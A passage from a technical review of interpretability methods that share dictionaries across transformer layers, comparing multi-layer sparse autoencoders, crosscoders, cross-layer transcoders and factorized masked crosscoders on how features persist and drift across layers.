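| Layer 0 | 0.182 | 1.302 | 4.466 | 4.282 | 3.666 |
| Layer 1 | 0.872 | 0.254 | 2.305 | 3.159 | 3.010 |
| Layer 2 | 1.511 | 0.882 | 0.542 | 1.873 | 2.563 |
| Layer 3 | 2.560 | 1.715 | 1.369 | 0.499 | 1.662 |
| Layer 4 | 3.713 | 2.826 | 2.986 | 1.647 | 0.369 |
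| All layers | 0.161 | 0.230 | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.432 |

The multi-layer SAE's error is slightly higher than the specialist's at every layer, averaging 0.109 against 0.099. It degrades predictions slightly less than the specialists do at layers 0 and 1, and more at layers 2 and 4. It has 32,768 latents, while the five specialists have 163,840 in total.

An SAE trained on one layer misses 30% to 47% of the variance one layer away and 57% to 65% two layers away. Not all of this error is evidence that features change direction, because the SAE also learns an offset that suits its own layer. It will poorly reconstruct a neighbouring layer with a different average activation, even if every feature keeps its direction. Pythia-70m also has only six layers, so each changes the residual stream more than a layer in a deep model does.

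The comparison leaves out the last layer, because Lawson and colleagues expect its activations to represent only the next-token prediction. This makes the multi-layer SAE look better. Its average cross-entropy increase is 0.394 over the five layers compared, but the average reported for Pythia-70m as a whole is 0.565. If that figure weights all six layers equally, the increase at the last layer is about 1.4.

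They found the same overall pattern in Pythia-160m and 410m, with a sharp change in 410m between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5. They made no direct comparisons on larger models, including Gemma and Llama, so their results don't show how much worse a shared dictionary is there than a single-layer SAE trained with the same settings.

### How to measure persistence

Lawson and colleagues describe each latent by where in the model it is active. They take $z_j(x_{t,\ell})$, the activation of latent $j$ for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and divide it by the latent's total over all layers, which gives a probability distribution over layers:

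$$P(L = \ell \mid T = t, J = j) = \frac{z_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(x_{t,\ell'})} .$$

A latent with strength 3 at layer 5 and strength 1 at layer 6 has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at one layer only, and grows as its activity spreads out. They compute it for one latent on one token, for one latent over all the tokens that activate it, and over all latents and tokens together. Models with more layers have larger variances, so they use two ratios:

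$$\text{pooled share} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{per-token share} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]} .$$

The pooled share is zero if each latent appears at only one layer, and near one if each latent appears at every layer. The per-token share measures how much of a latent's spread across layers occurs within a single token.

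Consider a latent that is active at layer 2 on one token and at layer 10 on another. Its average layer is 6, and both tokens are 4 layers away from it, so the pooled variance is 16. On each token separately, the variance is 0. A different latent is equally active at layers 2 to 10 on every token. Its average layer is also 6, and its variance is

$$\frac{16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16}{9} \approx 6.67,$$

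both pooled and on each token.

| Latent | Pooled variance | Variance on one token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 on one token, layer 10 on another | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 2 to 10 on every token | 6.67 | 6.67 | 1 |

Only the latent in the lower row persists, but the other has the larger pooled variance. A high pooled share therefore doesn't indicate whether a latent persists, and the relevant measure is the per-token share.

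### Latents appear at many depths but rarely stay on

Over 10 million tokens, the pooled share was between 54% and 88%, and generally higher in larger models. The per-token share was about 1% to 10%. According to the abstract, the pooled variance is about two orders of magnitude larger than the variance for a single token. That matches the 1% end of the per-token range, but at the 10% end the gap is one order of magnitude.

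The same latent may be active at layer 2 for one token and at layer 10 for another, but on a given token it is mostly active at a few neighboring layers. Lawson and colleagues plotted every active latent for the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" and found that most were active at a single layer. The plots looked similar for GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama, although Llama 3.2 3B had more latents that were active only at the first layer.

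A French latent could switch on at different depths for different words, because a word like "bonjour" identifies a text as French immediately, while an ambiguous word may need several layers of attention to its context. Surprisingly, the latent then switches off in later layers.

Latents stay active across more layers than the ratio suggests, because variance grows with the square of distance. Suppose a latent in a 24-layer model is equally active over a run of consecutive layers on each token, and the run can start anywhere it fits. A run of two layers gives a per-token share of 0.6%, three layers give 1.6%, and six layers give 9%. A share of 1% to 10% is therefore consistent with typical runs of about three to six layers in a model of this depth. It is also consistent with a mixture in which most latents are active at one layer and a few at many, and the single-prompt pictures look more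 like this mixture.

Lawson and colleagues also calculated the entropy of each latent's pooled distribution, which measures how evenly the latent covers the layers, regardless of how far apart they are. By that measure, the latent active at layers 2 to 10 is more spread out than the one active only at layers 2 and 10, the reverse of their ranking by pooled variance. They also counted the layers where a latent was active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, although the result depends strongly on that cutoff. When they made the dictionary wider, the pooled share rose, but the entropy and the number of active layers fell. In larger models, the pooled share and the entropy were higher, but the fraction of layers where a latent was active was not.

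Lawson and colleagues did not examine what individual latents respond to, so it is unknown whether a latent active at layer 2 on one token and at layer 10 on another represents the same concept at both layers.

A latent could switch off after one layer for several reasons. The model may have dropped the feature, or started to encode it in a different direction, which a shared latent can't follow. The feature may also be unchanged but too weak to be among the 32 latents that TopK keeps. Lawson and colleagues mainly blame the change in direction, along with the increasingly large updates that later layers make.

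### Drifting directions

To test for drift, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens, a method by Belrose and colleagues. It learns an affine map for each layer that translates the layer's activation into the form used at the last layer, and trains the map so that the model's final step gives nearly the same next-token prediction as the full model. In the multi-layer version, the SAE reads the translated vector

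$$x' = x + W_\ell\, x + b_\ell$$

and an inverse map takes the reconstruction $\hat{x}'$ back to the original space:

$$\hat{x} = (I + W_\ell)^{-1}(\hat{x}' - b_\ell) .$$

If the French directions at layers 5 and 10 differ but the lens maps both to the same direction, one French latent can be active at both layers.

They expected latents to stay on longer, but they saw only a modest increase in the plots. The pooled share fell to between 37% and 41%, and the per-token share rose. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the pooled variance is the denominator of the per-token share. If the pooled share falls from 54% to 39% and everything else stays the same, the per-token share rises by a factor of about 1.4 even though no latent stays on longer.

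This result is weak evidence against drift, because the tuned lens did not align the layers. Single-layer SAEs trained on translated activations of Pythia-70m still missed 30% to 49% of the variance one layer away, about the same as without the lens. Predictions generally got worse with the lens. For example, the SAE from layer 4 raised cross-entropy by 8.7 on layer 0, compared with 3.7 without the lens. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, and a map can do this without giving each feature the same direction at every layer.

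Some of the tuned-lens results are also hard to believe. They are better than the standard results for Pythia-70m and 160m, but the cross-entropy increase for Pythia-410m is twice as large, at 0.827 instead of 0.414. At one layer of Pythia-70m the increase was −1.677, which would mean the reconstruction made the correct token more than five times as probable as the model's own activation did. Lawson and colleagues call the negative values surprising and don't explain them.

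Drift could also lead a shared dictionary to learn several latents for one feature, each for a different range of layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for such duplicates by measuring the similarity between every pair of decoder directions and comparing the results with two artificial sets. One set contained only random directions. The other contained noisy copies of each random direction, one per layer, with a similarity of around 0.5 to one another. The real dictionaries had slightly more pairs of similar directions than the random set, but far fewer than the set with copies. A latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour averaged between 0.18 and 0.28, depending on the model.

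This makes near-copies unlikely, but the test would miss duplicates whose directions have drifted far apart. A shared dictionary gains little from learning two latents with almost the same direction, since one could replace both. It needs a second latent when a feature's direction changes a lot across layers, and the two latents may then be no more similar than ordinary neighbours.

There is evidence that directions can move that far. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) studied 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 language models. For each concept, Henry took pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express it, and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction at each layer. Henry then compared the directions at the start and end of the main range of layers around a peak in how well the two groups separate. The average cosine similarity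 was 0.285, and the similarity was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model. With estimation error alone, the average would have been about 0.97.

A shared latent could not follow a rotation this large. If the French feature starts with strength 2 along the latent's direction and keeps its overall strength while turning to a cosine of 0.285 with that direction, its strength along the latent's direction falls to 0.57. The feature's direction is more stable once the rotation stops. Henry found an average similarity of 0.828 between the last layer of a range and the next layer, excluding ranges that end at the model's last layer.

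However, these directions are differences between averages, not SAE latents, so each one mixes every feature that distinguishes the two groups. Formal and informal sentences may differ mainly in vocabulary at layer 3 and in the implied social setting at layer 15. The difference between averages would then rotate even if each feature kept the same direction across layers. Henry also estimates the direction at each layer separately, so the rotation is a difference between independent measurements.

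Poduval and colleagues fitted affine maps between layers, and these maps explained a large share of the later layer's variance. This is consistent with feature directions drifting between layers, but equally consistent with them staying the same, since an affine map can also leave directions unchanged.

If directions change gradually from layer to layer, one dictionary should fit a few neighbouring layers better than it fits all of them. *Group-SAE* (2024) explores this compromise.

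### Features that do not last

Some features probably disappear, since Patrawala and colleagues found corrections from layer to layer. But they did not find such corrections in GPT-2, and the latents that Lawson and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small switch off in much the same way as those in Pythia. Cancellation between neighbouring layers therefore can't fully explain why latents switch off.

Studies of separately trained dictionaries also find that few latents persist across layers, as Balcells and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports an extreme case, comparing SAEs at every layer of models trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2% to 3% of latents at any layer had a decoder direction similar to that of a latent at the next layer, and 98.2% of those at layer 0 lasted for three layers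 or fewer. Of the few that lasted longer, 3.7% matched known biology, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones.

In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, retraining alone produced mismatches for about a quarter of latents, not 97%. Either the features are specific to one layer or their directions change at every layer, and comparing decoder directions can't distinguish the two. It is also unclear how much results from a gene model apply to language models.

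Whether a feature persists across layers seems to depend on the kind of feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches latents at layers 5 and 6 by direction and compares their automatically written descriptions. The most closely matched pairs had an average description similarity of 0.682, against 0.157 for the least closely matched. Most of the closely matched pairs were latents for a single token, usually a name such as "Cruz", "Matt" or "Scott".

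Latents that respond to single tokens plausibly persist across layers, because the identity of the current token is in the residual stream from the start and later layers may keep using it. A latent for a temporary step in a calculation is less likely to persist. An average over all the latents of a multi-layer SAE, like the per-token share, hides such differences. Reporting persistence separately for single-token latents and latents that depend on context would be more informative.

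### The limit of 32 active latents

TopK can switch a latent off even when its feature has not changed. Suppose only two latents can be active per vector. At layer 5, the French feature has strength 2 and the legal-text feature has strength 1, so both latents are active. Layer 6 adds a contracts feature with strength 1.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. TopK now keeps the latents for French and contracts and switches off the one for legal text.

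Later layers probably do need more latents than early ones. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes a suite without a fixed number of active latents:

| Layer | Average number of active latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.6% |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% |
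| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% |

With a limit of 32, a dictionary for this model would have more latents than it needs up to layer 3 and too few from layer 5 onwards. The suite may overstate the trend, because its SAEs use an L1 penalty. Doubling the length of an activation vector quadruples the squared error that a latent can remove but only doubles its penalty. An SAE with the same penalty coefficient therefore uses more latents in later layers just because the vectors there are longer.

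Spare TopK slots in the early layers could also distort the measurement. TopK fills them with the next-largest latents, including some that are barely active and may not return at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues average the per-token share over all the tokens where a latent is active at any layer, however weakly, so these weak activations count as much as strong ones. A latent that is active at only one layer, with strength 0.01, counts as an example of zero persistence.

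If layers differ in their average activation, a single shared offset can't fit them all, and the SAE may have to use some of its 32 active latents at each layer to encode the difference. These latents would be tied to particular layers without representing a concept.

Results for different limits somewhat support this explanation. Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries with limits of 16 to 512 active latents. As the limit rose, the entropy of the latents' distributions over layers tended to increase, and so did the number of layers where the average latent was active, up to a point. However, a latent with more chances to be active will reach more layers anyway, and both measures pool tokens, so they don't show that latents stayed active across more layers on the same token.

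Measurements across tokens give a rough idea of how often a weak latent drops out briefly. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) tracks latents of ordinary SAEs from one token to the next, using the 1,000 latents at each layer that are active on the most tokens. For a typical latent, 5% to 11% of its periods of activity ended with a gap of exactly one token before it became active again. A fixed threshold or the TopK limit could cause these gaps, since either can cut off a latent that is only just active. If latents dropped out about as often between layers, these gaps would account for only a small part of the missing persistence. But the rate between layers may differ, and a latent that permanently loses its place to stronger ones would not show up as a gap.

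A latent can turn off at later layers while its feature is still present, either because the feature's direction drifts or because TopK limits how many latents can be on. Both can happen together, since drift weakens the latent's signal and makes TopK more likely to drop it. Training a multi-layer SAE with a learned threshold for each latent, as in JumpReLU, would let later layers use more latents while keeping the directions shared. If latents then stayed on much longer, the fixed limit would be largely responsible for the earlier shutoffs. If they didn't, the next step would be to let each latent's direction change from layer to layer.

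## Crosscoders: one set of latents that reads and writes all layers

A crosscoder is also a single dictionary for many layers, but each latent can have a different direction at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in October 2024, in a note they describe as preliminary. They found that many latents span several layers and that their directions change substantially across those layers.

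### How a crosscoder works

For each token, a crosscoder takes the activations $h_\ell$ from all the layers, multiplies each by that layer's own encoder matrix, and adds the results. Each layer then has its own decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} .$$

A crosscoder computes one set of latent activations $z$ per token, whereas a multi-layer SAE computes a new set at each layer. The crosscoder's encoder adds up the layers' contributions before applying the ReLU, so a latent can be active even when no single layer would activate it. For example, if the offset is −1 and each of four layers contributes 0.4, the latent's activation is 0.6, but any one of those layers alone would leave it at zero.

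The separate decoders let a latent have a different strength at each layer. If the French feature has strength 1.2 after layer 5 and 2.0 after layer 6, a latent with activation 2 can reproduce both if its decoder vector has length 0.6 at layer 5 and 1 at layer 6.

The loss adds the reconstruction errors of all the layers to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert_2 ,$$

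where $d_i^{\ell}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. The penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the sum of its decoder lengths. It might seem more natural to join the decoder directions into one long vector and use its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths.

The two versions differ for latents that span several layers. For a latent with activation 2 and decoder length 1 at each of four layers, the sum gives a penalty of 2 × 4 = 8, the same as four separate SAEs with one such latent each. The joint length gives 2 × √4 = 4, so the crosscoder would get a lower loss than the SAEs by spreading a latent over layers. Lindsey and colleagues use the sum partly to keep the crosscoder's loss comparable to the SAEs' loss, and partly because it also finds latents specific to one layer. They note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between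 squared error and the number of active latents over the whole model, so it may suit researchers who don't need comparable losses or layer-specific latents.

The sum still favours widely shared latents when the dictionary is small. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give evidence from crosscoders that compare two models instead of several layers. They explain that a latent shared by both models is penalised twice as much but also removes error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. In real models, latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference on artificial data with 700 true features, using a crosscoder with only 1,024 latents. It vanished with 450 features and 4,096 latents.

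The same arithmetic should apply to layers. In an 18-layer crosscoder, a feature that is equally strong at every layer offers 18 times the net benefit of one found at a single layer. A narrow crosscoder therefore probably covers features present at only a few layers poorly, although this is an extrapolation from models to layers.

### Two definitions of the same feature

Lindsey and colleagues write that, as far as they know, Yun and colleagues (2021) were the first to track features across layers without choosing the features in advance. In Yun and colleagues' method, as in a multi-layer SAE, a feature is the same at two layers if it has the same direction at both, while in a crosscoder it is the same if it is active on the same tokens, whatever its direction.

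The definitions give different answers in some simple cases:

| What the model does | Multi-layer SAE | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| French keeps its strength but turns by 90 degrees between layers 5 and 10 | Two latents | One latent with two directions |
| French keeps its direction, but appears at layer 2 for some tokens and at layer 10 for others | One latent, active from different layers onwards | At least two latents for an accurate description |
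| One concept at layer 5 and another at layer 12 are always present on the same tokens | Two latents | Possibly one latent |

A crosscoder latent's decoder lengths are the same for every token, so its activation can only scale the whole pattern over layers up or down. A crosscoder therefore needs extra latents when a feature appears at different depths on different tokens. This could be a common problem, since the latents Lawson and colleagues studied often varied in depth from token to token.

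A crosscoder can also merge different concepts that always occur together. Suppose the model represents "this text is in French" at layer 5 and "the next word should be French" at layer 12. If both are present on the same tokens, one latent can describe them, and a researcher could mistake it for a single concept that lasts from layer 5 to layer 12. A latent that spans many layers is therefore evidence that something persists on those tokens, but not necessarily the same concept.

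### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. They scaled each layer's activations so that the layers contributed about equally, and used the same penalty coefficient throughout. For each compute budget, they searched for the best number of latents and training steps.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. It could use one latent where the SAEs needed several copies, which left more latents for other features. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss.

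A crosscoder latent takes much more compute to train than an SAE latent because it has weights for every layer. A crosscoder with a million latents takes as much compute per step as 18 SAEs of the same size. If both methods trained for the same number of steps and the crosscoder needed only twice the compute of the SAEs, each crosscoder latent would replace about nine SAE latents. It would have to replace 18 to match the SAEs' compute.

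This loss measures how well the dictionary describes each layer, since it penalizes a latent separately at every layer where it has a decoder direction. Lindsey and colleagues also compared the crosscoder with the 18 SAEs on reconstruction error against the total number of active latents, summing L0 over the SAEs. The crosscoder did far better, because a feature that persists across layers counts once instead of once per layer.

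Part of this advantage comes from how latents are counted, because each crosscoder latent has 18 decoder directions. But someone reading a list of what the model represents on a given token still has far fewer latents to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues report only an informal impression that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents, and that those strongest at a given layer resemble the latents of an SAE trained there.

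### Where latents are strongest

The length of a latent's decoder direction at a layer shows how strongly the latent contributes there. Lindsey and colleagues plotted these lengths for 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked at one layer and declined on either side, more often gradually than suddenly. Many had substantial lengths at most or even all layers.

Cross-layer superposition would produce a gradual build-up, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that a build-up isn't proof of it, because one layer could produce the whole feature and later layers could amplify it. They think only further work, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved, could distinguish the two explanations.

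A model has to keep amplifying a feature that later layers need, because the residual stream grows with depth. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so a feature that keeps the same absolute strength has less and less influence as the stream grows. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Heimersheim and Turner's observation that this growth is exponential in several model families, and report the same growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic.

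Because Lindsey and colleagues scaled every layer to a similar size, a feature of constant strength would appear to fade in the plots as the residual stream grows. If the stream grew by 10% per layer, the feature's decoder length would halve in about seven layers. Averaging can also make a sudden start look gradual. If a feature first appears at full strength at layer 5 on half of its tokens and at layer 8 on the rest, the best decoder length for layers 5 to 7 is about half the full length, even though the feature is either absent or at full strength on each token.

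In another experiment, they trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, and looked for groups of layers that tend to share latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the later layers formed another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. This early result suggests that the middle layers change most in kind as models grow.

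### How far directions drift

Lindsey and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder directions at different layers. In one of their three examples, the latent's direction drifts about as quickly as its strength fades. In another, the direction stays fairly stable wherever the latent is strong. In the third, the latent is present throughout the model, but its direction changes rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, most directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially even where the latent remained strong.

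This supports the suspicion that drift is one reason latents in multi-layer SAEs switch off. But a crosscoder latent can also change direction because it has combined two concepts that occur on the same tokens. The measured drift therefore includes changes of concept as well as changes in how the model encodes a single concept.

In a smaller experiment on how directions might change within one layer, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder whose latents read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those specific to the stream, those specific to the MLP's output, and those shared by both. The shared latents had similar directions in the two places slightly more often than not, but the similarity varied widely and was low overall. This would explain drift if MLPs pass on many features with the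 same meaning but a different direction, which mixes with the old one when the MLP's output is added to the stream.

The latents specific to the output were often more abstract than their inputs. For example, one responded to words for uniqueness such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its strongest inputs responded to one such word.

### Windows and causal versions

The original crosscoder is acausal, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines as reconstructing the same layers that it takes as input. A causal crosscoder predicts later layers from earlier ones. The acausal version is awkward for tracing how a model computes something, because a latent's activation can depend on layer 18 even if the latent is strongest at layer 3. Lindsey and colleagues tried several versions with restricted connections:

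| Version | Layers a latent reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Global, acausal | All | All layers |
| Local window | A few neighbouring layers | The same layers |
| Weakly causal | One | That layer and all later ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder (strictly causal) | One | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

They hoped that local windows would keep most of the benefit of sharing with less compute. They varied the window from one layer, which is the same as separate SAEs, to all 18. The loss changed roughly in proportion to the window size, and no width gave an especially good trade-off. A crosscoder with windows performed about as well as a smaller global one trained with the same compute. This fits the plots of decoder lengths, where latents extend over very different numbers of layers, so no single window suits them all.

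Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as global ones to reach the same loss. For the same compute, they did slightly better than global crosscoders and slightly worse than separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues think weakly causal crosscoders might beat separate SAEs if the code skipped inactive latents in the decoder, where these crosscoders use most of their compute.

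The weakly causal version simplifies circuits. If a latent at layer 10 depends on one that reads layer 1, a researcher can link them directly, without following copies through the layers between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives this as a main benefit of crosscoders. Google DeepMind chose weakly causal crosscoders for its newer suite, according to *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one of the models.

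Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues used for circuit tracing in 2025, reconstruct MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. The latents at each layer read the stream there, and the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ sums the contributions from latents at that layer and all earlier ones, $\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} z_{\ell'}$. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest version trained on the 18-layer model replaced all of its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, chosen to exclude easy predictions. In their graphs of the steps leading to an output, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders at each layer with the same total number of latents.

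Shorter paths are easier to follow but may leave out steps that the model takes. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model of logical operations whose true computation is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs.

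### Changing a latent at one layer

Steering with a single-layer SAE happens at that SAE's layer, but a crosscoder latent has a direction at every layer, so it isn't obvious which layer or layers to steer.

Adding a latent's direction at every layer repeats the same change. Suppose a French latent has the same direction, with length 1, at layers 5 to 8, and a researcher wants to add 2 units of French. Because the residual stream is a sum, adding 2 units at each of the four layers would leave about 8 units after layer 8 if the model didn't correct for them. Adding 2 units only at layer 5 avoids this, but it tests only the latent's layer 5 direction. If a latent's direction normally changes across layers, the model may not change the added vector in the same way.

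Computing an acausal crosscoder's latents requires activations from layers after the one being changed, so the researcher has to run the model once to get the latents and again to make the change. The latents from the first run no longer describe the altered run.

To avoid repeated counting with cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers, hold the MLPs in that range at those values, and let the later layers run normally. The change then counts only once, but the researcher has to choose where the range ends. If a latent at layer 1 activates another at layer 3 and the range ends at layer 5, the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite at least some of the effects of that activation. If the range ends too late, few layers are left to respond.

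They usually tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which biases the results towards confirming the hypothesis. Because they hold the attention patterns fixed, a direct link between two latents will also always pass the test if the range ends at the layer where the later latent reads, so the test is informative only about effects further along the chain. Another method recomputes the latents within the range, which captures the knock-on effects but lets errors accumulate.

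Over 20 prompts, the influence that their graphs predicted between two latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier latent. In a broader test, they made the same change in the model and in the version built from transcoder latents. The two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but diverged more in later layers.

### Do the latents use more than one layer?

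The plots of decoder lengths show where a latent writes, but not which layers determine its activation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both. For each latent, they define norm coherence as the sum of its decoder lengths over the layers divided by the largest one. For functional coherence, they replace one layer's input with zeros, measure the average relative change in the latent's activation, and repeat this for every layer:

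$$c_i^{\text{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert_2}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert_2}, \qquad c_i^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}, \qquad S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i - z_i^{(\ell \to 0)}}{z_i}\right|\right],$$

where $z_i^{(\ell \to 0)}$ is the activation without layer $\ell$. With eight layers, both measures range from 1, if only one layer matters, to 8, if all matter equally.

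In a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410m, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoder latents model information from only two layers on average. But an average of 2 could also arise if removing one layer changed a latent's activation by 100% and removing any of the other seven changed it by 14%.

They attribute the low value to two gaps in the design. Nothing connects a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and the loss doesn't discourage a latent from relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoders (fmxcoders) address both gaps.

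The factorization replaces the separate weight matrices with products of smaller ones. In the main version, a tensor ring, the encoder weight from coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ is

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell),$$

where the trace adds up the diagonal entries of the product. There is one matrix $A_j$ for each coordinate, one $B_i$ for each latent and one $C_\ell$ for each layer. For GPT-2 small, the $C_\ell$ are 25 by 5, so eight layers have just 1,000 numbers to describe them, and all 16,384 latents share these. The $B_i$ take up nearly all of the 100 million encoder weights, about the same total as in a standard crosscoder. The decoder has its own matrices of the same kind. The factorization therefore doesn't make the model smaller, but it ties each latent's weights at different layers together.

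During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being masked with zeros for each token, and the crosscoder still has to reconstruct the original activations at all layers. With eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one. A latent that reads from only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favours latents that can also read from other layers.

Demou and colleagues tested this on eight middle layers of four models. The SAEs, crosscoders and fmxcoders all had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. In the table, FVU is calculated from the explained variance they report. F1 is the average score, out of 100, for detecting a class with the single best latent on six text classification tasks.

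| Measure | Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | GPT-2 small | 0.074 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| FVU | Pythia-410m | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| FVU | Pythia-1.4B | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| FVU | Gemma 2 2B | 0.130 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| F1 | GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| F1 | Pythia-410m | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
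| F1 | Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| F1 | Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder reconstructed activations worst on all four models, and its latents were 14 to 18 points worse than SAE latents at detecting classes on three of them. Some of the reconstruction gap is expected because the crosscoder has to describe eight layers with the same number of latents that an SAE has for one. The fmxcoders had the same constraint but nearly matched or improved on the SAEs' reconstruction, and their latents detected classes better on every model.

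These gains don't come from using more layers. Factorization alone left functional coherence at about 2 on Pythia-410m but produced the best F1 scores. Adding masking roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. In a wider set of runs on the same model, raising the masking rate to 10% lowered F1 by up to 14 points. So the standard crosscoder's poor scores probably come more from its unconstrained weights than from its reliance on one or two layers. Masking a standard crosscoder without factorizing it barely changed functional coherence, which Demou and colleagues attribute to the fact that nothing links a latent's weights at different layers.

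Functional coherence measures how many layers a latent needs to detect its feature, so a feature with low functional coherence can also persist across layers. Each latent in a weakly causal crosscoder reads one layer and so has a functional coherence of exactly 1, but it can still describe a feature at every later layer. One fmxcoder latent that detects digits has a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. Whether a token is a digit is clear from its embedding and probably remains in the residual stream, so the crosscoder only needs to read it once.

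It does seem to separate different kinds of latent. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, latents with values near 7 responded to US states and cities, verbs of advocacy or words for negative feelings. Those with values of 1 responded to digits, closing brackets or fragments of words. To check this more widely, Demou and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each latent represented a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation:

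| Model | Standard crosscoder: concepts | Standard crosscoder: surface patterns | Masked fmxcoder: concepts | Masked fmxcoder: surface patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410m | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The fmxcoders had 3 to 13 times as many concept latents. The remaining latents didn't fit clearly into either group. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge doesn't always make this distinction reliably. The counts also don't include SAEs, so they show an improvement only over standard crosscoders.

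The results come from one training run per design and model, and from eight neighbouring layers in the middle of each model. A feature's direction has less room to change across eight layers than across a whole model. A factorization that ties the layers together might fit less well from the first layer to the last, where Lindsey and colleagues found that feature directions could change a great deal.

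## Sharing a dictionary among some layers, or choosing one layer per token

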